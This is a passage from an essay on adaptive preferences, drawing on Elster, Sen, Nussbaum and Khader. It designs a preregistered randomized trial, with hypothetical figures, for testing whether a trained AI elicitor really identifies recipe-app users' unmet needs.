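The opposite problem is a loss that people no longer feel. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. In the cases considered so far, a limited option set hides what people want, but here it changes what they want. Even a learner with perfect information about the fox's options and current preferences would detect nothing missing.

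The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, who were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen concluded that people can be seriously deprived without saying so. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that governments should therefore secure certain capabilities, such as bodily health and education, for everyone, including people who do not ask for them.

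An elicitor could use a list like Nussbaum's to decide what to ask about. If the elicitor also used the list to override people's answers, its designers could claim to have discovered any need they liked. Serene Khader warns in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) against assuming that deprived people are poor judges of their own interests. A woman who eats less than her husband may value her health highly and be choosing the best of several bad options. Khader recommends working with people to identify which changes would help them flourish.

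An elicitor may therefore learn more by asking about a wider set of options. A woman might answer "no" to "Do you want more food?" because she assumes that her husband would have to eat less. Asking "What would you choose if there were plenty for both of you?" changes the options she has in mind. If her preferences themselves have adapted, even that question may fail, and she might recognize what she was missing only after living with the better option for a while. Her new preference could also be an adaptation to her new circumstances, but she would at least have experienced both options.

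### A trial of a trained elicitor

Software is a practical setting for a strong test because developers can build a feature quickly and remove it easily. A recipe app with many users could run the following trial.

1. The elicitor interviews 200 users. Researchers choose three of the needs it reports that neither the app nor its rivals meet, and developers build a feature for each. They also build a decoy, an equally polished feature that meets none of the reported needs.
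2. The researchers preregister the needs, the features, the definition of uptake and the analysis.
3. They randomly divide 5,000 other users into two groups. The elicitor questions the first group about their needs and privately records which of the three each person has. It asks the second group placebo questions for the same length of time, such as how they found the app. It does not mention new features to either group.
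4. Two weeks later, everyone receives the same notice about the four features and $10 to spend on them or keep. Each feature costs $2 a month and stops working unless the user renews it.
5. The researchers record who buys each feature and who is still renewing it after three months. After six months, someone unconnected with the elicitor asks the buyers whether the feature meets a need they care about.

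Suppose the results for one of the features are as follows.

| Group | Share who buy |
|---|---|
| Questioned; elicitor reported the need (30% of the group) | 40% |
| Questioned; elicitor did not report the need (70%) | 10% |
| Everyone questioned | 19% |
| Everyone given placebo questions | 16% |

The gap of 30 percentage points between the first two rows may overstate how well the elicitor identified existing needs, because its questions may have caused some of the purchases. The researchers can use the placebo group to separate the two effects. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the elicitor would have reported the need for about 30% of the placebo group too. If questioning has no effect on the other 70%, then 10% of them buy the feature, which accounts for 7 points of the placebo group's 16% purchase rate. The remaining 9 points come from the 30%, so 9/0.3 = 30% of those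 people buy without any questions about the need. Therefore, 20 points of the 30-point gap existed beforehand, and the questions added 10. With 2,500 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting an added effect of that size.

By the same figures, the elicitor would have identified 9 of every 16 buyers in the placebo group, or 56%, and missed the other 7. Sivakumar and colleagues could not calculate such a figure for latent requirements because they had no record of the needs their model missed.

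The decoy tests the assumption behind the calculation. If people in the questioned group also buy the decoy more often, the conversation has probably made them more interested in new features generally. A third group of 2,500 people, questioned by the version of the model from before its training, would show whether the training made any difference.

Questioning may raise purchases for a good reason, since an elicitor is supposed to help people recognise needs they had overlooked. To check, the researchers can repeat the calculation with renewals and with the later endorsements. If most of the 10-point increase disappears within three months, the questions probably persuaded people to buy something they did not need. If the extra buyers stay and still endorse the need after six months, the questions more likely helped them recognise it.

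The researchers could test for adapted preferences by randomly giving people who bought nothing a free month of either a real feature or the decoy. If more people then pay to keep the real feature than the decoy, some of them had a use for it that they could not see, or no longer felt, until they tried it. A month with a recipe app tests only a mild case. For the deprivation Sen described, the new option would be something like reliable food or medical care, and people might need years with it before their answers changed.
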